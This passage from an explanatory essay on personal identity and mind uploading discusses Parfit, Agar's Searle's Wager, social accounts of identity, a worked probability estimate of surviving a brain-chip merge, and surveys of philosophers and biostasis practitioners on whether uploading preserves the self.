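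Buddhist philosophers disagreed about whether persons are real. According to Coseru, Buddhist reductionists denied that composite things exist but did not explain away consciousness. The Personalists, a rival school, held that persons are real, although they are neither identical to their bodies and mental processes nor different from them. They argued in one text that if there were no self at all, nobody could kill or be killed. Likewise, if there are no persons, it is hard to explain why a clinic that destroyed its customers' brains and sent home happy replacements would be killing anyone, especially if the replacements carried out the customers' plans and no family ever grieved.

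### Caring about your own future

Many people want the successor to be them. One reader of the blog post would rather lose all their memories and personality than die, and would not care if somebody else had their thoughts afterward. The post recommends the opposite preferences. Chalmers says that if someone killed him but spared his exact twin, the twin's survival might be some consolation, but his own survival would be much better.

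Parfit could reply that the twin is not psychologically continuous with Chalmers. Jake Sullivan is a harder case, because his android did get its memories from him. Before the scan, he could look forward to the android's life. Afterward, the man who climbs out of the scanner still has a brain tumor. On Parfit's view, he would lose little more by dying than the time since the scan, but most people in his place would still be afraid to die.

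The blog post treats this fear as a natural confusion. According to the post, experiences belong to particular moments. There is something it is like to be Fred today and something it is like to be Lefty tomorrow, but there is no further fact about what tomorrow will be like for the Fred of today. Defenders of consciousness-based theories can reject this view because even tasting chocolate takes time, and the taste seems to continue from one moment to the next. If they are right, you can reasonably ask whether your experience will continue into the successor's.

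### What an unfeeling successor would keep

Parfit's argument is less favorable to a successor that feels nothing. When a reader asked about a silicon duplicate without experiences, the post's author replied that the psychological continuity we care about involves conscious mental states, and that such zombies have, in an important sense, no real beliefs or desires. On this version of reductionism, an unfeeling successor would not give you what matters in survival, no matter how well it remembered your life.

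If you want your children to have enough money, your book to reach its readers and your employees to keep their jobs, an unfeeling successor could arrange all this, like a capable executor of your will. But you may also want to watch your children grow up, and the successor could be there without experiencing any of it. Your husband would lose something as well, even if he never found out, because his companion would behave lovingly without feeling any love.

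Consciousness does not guarantee that a successor will carry out your wishes. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) suspects that radical enhancement might leave people able to protect their families but no longer interested in doing so. He thinks most parents would find losing the interest as chilling as losing the ability. A conscious superintelligence with your memories might therefore do less for your children than a nonconscious machine that kept your priorities.

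### Whether other people accept the successor

Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human ('Mind Uploading')*, argue that personal identity is in large part a social construct. Their main example is the Dalai Lama, whose identity, in Tibetan tradition, passes from one body to another. When a Dalai Lama dies, his followers look for his reincarnation. They may consult a letter he left, or see whether a child recognizes his possessions and the people close to him. If several candidates remain, they can choose among them by divination with balls of dough. The dead man's disciples then raise the child, who learns to think of himself as the same figure.

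Bamford and Danaher use reincarnation only as an example, to distinguish two ways in which society can make something what it is. People make a wristwatch, but it would still be a wristwatch if their society collapsed. A prime minister holds office only as long as people accept the rules that put her there. In their view, your sense of who you are is mostly like the wristwatch, because it develops through other people, while your roles, rights and duties are mostly like the prime minister's office, because they last only as long as others recognize them.

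When Scott Bolzan lost his memories to amnesia, people who knew him helped him resume his old life. Benjaman Kyle, who also had amnesia, had nobody to do this for him and had to build a new identity. An upload would similarly need friends, banks and courts willing to treat it as the original person.

Bamford and Danaher disagree about how far to take this. Bamford thinks there is no objective truth about which identity belongs to which human, only people's beliefs about it. Danaher thinks this view may miss something, because a hermit who had never met anyone would still have some identity, though a very limited one.

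Danaher's doubt seems justified. Suppose one country legally treats people with fully artificial brains as the same people as before, and a neighboring country treats them as dead. A woman with such a brain who crosses into the second country loses her property and her marriage, but this makes no difference to whether the toothache she expects tomorrow will be hers. Social acceptance could therefore decide whether DigiDave owns Dave's house without deciding whether Dave has survived.

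### Working out the odds

A customer who cares about surviving in the strict sense has to combine her uncertainty about consciousness with her uncertainty about identity:

P(you survive) = P(conscious) × P(you, if conscious) + P(not conscious) × P(you, if not conscious)

P is probability. The first product is the chance that the merged being is conscious and is you, and the second is the chance that it is unconscious but still you.

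Suppose a customer thinks there is an 80% chance that Merge's chips will keep the merged being conscious. If they do, she thinks there is a 60% chance that it will be her. If they do not, she allows a 30% chance that it will still be her, because animalism may be true and her body will still be alive. Her estimates give the four possible outcomes these chances:

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
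|---|---|---|
| Conscious, and you | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Conscious, but not you | 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Not conscious, but still you | 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Neither conscious nor you | 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.14 |

Her chance of surviving is 0.48 + 0.06, or 54%. If consciousness is necessary for survival, P(you, if not conscious) is zero and her chance falls to 48%. Learning for certain that the chips support consciousness would raise her chance to 60%. No test of consciousness could raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about identity.

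How she should judge these odds depends on what she values. If she wants only to exist, she has a 54% chance of getting what she wants. If she wants to have experiences herself, she has a 48% chance. If she agrees with Parfit, and the merged being would have the right psychological connection with her whenever it was conscious, the first two outcomes are about equally good, and she has an 80% chance of getting one or the other.

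### Agar's wager

Agar argues that people should refuse to upload even if they think it would probably work. His argument, which he calls Searle's Wager, begins with a thought experiment by John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to write in reply to the ones he receives. People outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of it. Searle concludes that computers, which also manipulate symbols by rules, understand nothing either. Agar claims only that a reasonable person cannot dismiss the possibility that Searle is right, and suggests that someone 80% confident that computers can think should leave perhaps a 20% chance that they cannot.

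Agar models the choice on Blaise Pascal's argument that it is rational to bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite. None of the rewards in Agar's version is infinite, so their size and the odds matter. If you refuse, you live and can still have enhancements that leave your brain intact. Uploading makes you far more intelligent if computers can think and kills you if they cannot.

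Suppose keeping your brain is worth 1 to you and death is worth 0. If uploading has an 80% chance of success, it is the better bet only if a successful upload would be worth more than 1.25, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Agar thinks a successful upload might be worth little more than keeping your brain. He compares a one-in-ten chance of $1 million with a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. The average winnings are the same, $100,000, but most people prefer the better chance of the smaller prize because $1 million already buys most of what they want. Likewise, modest enhancements might bring long life, health and easier language learning, and few of us have desires that only a vastly greater intelligence could satisfy.

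Agar also expects people to have a lot to lose by uploading, because he thinks medicine will probably learn to extend life faster than people age before anyone works out how to upload a mind. If it does not, some people may face the choice while dying of an incurable disease, and he accepts that uploading could then be rational for them.

Agar's wager leaves out one of the four outcomes, a conscious upload that isn't you, because he assumes that if computers can think, the upload will be both conscious and you. If there is only a 60% chance that a conscious upload would be you, the chance of success falls from 80% to 48%, and success would have to be worth more than about 2.1 to justify uploading. Anyone who shares his values has a stronger reason to refuse than he gives. Parfit's followers have a weaker reason, because to them a conscious upload with the right psychological connections is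 about as good as survival whether or not it is you.

In *Searle's wager*, Levy (2011) objects that a rule against doing anything that might kill you cannot guide anyone, because it would forbid too many things, including crossing a road. Levy also thinks the chance that uploading is fatal is probably lower than Agar recognizes. The first objection works against Agar's claim that uploading is irrational for anyone who is not certain it would work, but not against the comparison of odds and prizes, which is how people reasonably decide whether to cross a road.

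Danaher (2013), in *Can we upload our minds?*, would not bet on surviving as an upload, though he thinks a dying patient would have nothing to lose by trying. But a destructive scan could take away her last months, and the upload might have a terrible life. Its owners would control the computer its mind ran on, and they might not have its best interests at heart. This danger should frighten the patient more if she thinks the upload would be her.

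### Metaphysical humility

Schneider recommends what she calls metaphysical humility. Philosophers disagree deeply about what a person is, so she thinks we should be skeptical of anyone who promises to move your mind to a new material or drastically alter your brain without ending your life. Agar doubts whether computers can think, but Schneider's doubts would remain even if we knew the chips were conscious.

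Turner and Schneider want a government agency, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, to regulate brain enhancements and to require sellers to tell buyers about the dispute over identity, just as drug companies must disclose medical risks. They also suggest counseling like that used for genetic testing, where many American medical centers require patients to discuss the pros and cons with a counselor before the test and to return to discuss the results. With these measures, a customer of the Center for Mind Design would at least learn that her surgeon is not an authority on whether she will survive.

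Disclosure would protect people from false promises, but they would still have to decide whether to choose Merge. Refusing is easy to recommend to a healthy 30-year-old, but it also carries a risk for someone who will otherwise die within weeks. A drug leaflet can report how many patients in a trial had a stroke, whereas a leaflet for Merge could report only what people believe about survival.

### What people believe

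Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a larger follow-up to the 2009 PhilPapers survey. In 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 completed the survey. They repeated the question about the teletransporter, a machine that destroys your body and builds a duplicate. About 1,000 people also answered a new question on whether you would survive if a digital emulation replaced your brain.

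In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people after legal death in the hope of reviving them one day. Of the 46 people they invited, 22 responded. They asked whether the best possible emulation of a preserved brain would be a genuine revival that continued the person's experience.

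| Who answered | Procedure | Survival | Death, or not revival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2009 | Teletransporter | 38% | 31% |
| – with a psychological view of identity | Teletransporter | 67% | 22% |
| – with a biological view | Teletransporter | 12% | 70% |
| – with a further-fact view | Teletransporter | 33% | 47% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | Teletransporter | 35% | 40% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54% |
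| Biostasis practitioners, 2025 | Brain emulation | 73% | 23% |

The figures include people who only lean toward an answer. The rest were undecided or gave other answers. The two teletransporter results for all philosophers do not show that opinion changed, because the 2020 survey covered a wider group and counted answers differently.

Uploading may look worse than teletransportation because an upload might not be conscious, whereas few people would doubt that a teletransporter's living duplicate was. The philosophers who make up the 54% were not asked why they considered uploading death, so the figure combines those who think the upload would feel nothing with those who think it would be conscious but somebody else. We therefore cannot use it to estimate the separate terms in the formula.

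Agar guessed that a poll of philosophers of mind would show some hostility to Searle's argument. In the 2020 survey, which covered philosophers of all kinds, 67% accepted or leaned toward the view that Searle's Chinese room does not understand Chinese, and 18% that it does. Only 27% rejected or leaned against the idea that some future AI systems will be conscious, while 39% accepted or leaned toward it.

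Neither group is a random sample. The uploading question was one of 60 additional questions in the 2020 survey. The survey asked each philosopher ten of them, and many volunteered to answer more. Men and specialists in fields such as metaphysics were more likely to take part. Biostasis practitioners have chosen a career that makes sense only if revival is possible, and some depend on it for their income. McKenzie and colleagues also cite a survey in which only about half of people interested in cryonics thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. One practitioner pointed out that an accurate emulation of an enthusiast would be enthusiastic by definition, so uploads could not settle the question by telling us they had survived.

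Psychologists and philosophers have also tested versions of Bernard Williams's cases on people without philosophical training. Nichols and Bruno told participants that doctors had moved a patient's brain to a new body. On a scale from 0 to 9, average agreement that the patient survived was 5.95 if his memories and character were preserved and 4.09 if they were not. Both scores are close to the middle of the scale, so participants were far from certain. In another case, doctors erased a patient's psychology and then gave him painful injections, and participants tended to think he survived. They seemed to require psychological continuity for survival in the first case but not in the second.

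*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* tests whether such judgments are really inconsistent. For the first of two experiments, the researchers recruited 1,517 Americans online and kept 733 after excluding those who did not follow instructions or failed attention checks. They found no inconsistency and concluded that people think survival requires very little. Some of Nichols and Bruno's participants had mentioned continuing "experiences" or a "sense of feeling" when explaining their answers, which fits the idea that consciousness is what matters. But a living brain survives in all of these stories, so we can learn little about chips from the answers.

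Surveys can show that the disagreement is real and follows differences in theory, which is useful for Turner and Schneider's leaflet. But the 27.5% is not a customer's chance of surviving an upload. Bourget and Chalmers say it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth. Among philosophers who answered both surveys, support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points in 11 years, so another decade of argument may not produce agreement. Opinion has a more direct effect on the social side of identity. If Bamford and Danaher are right about that, a poll of customers' families, banks and judges would be a better guide to an upload's new life than a poll of philosophers.
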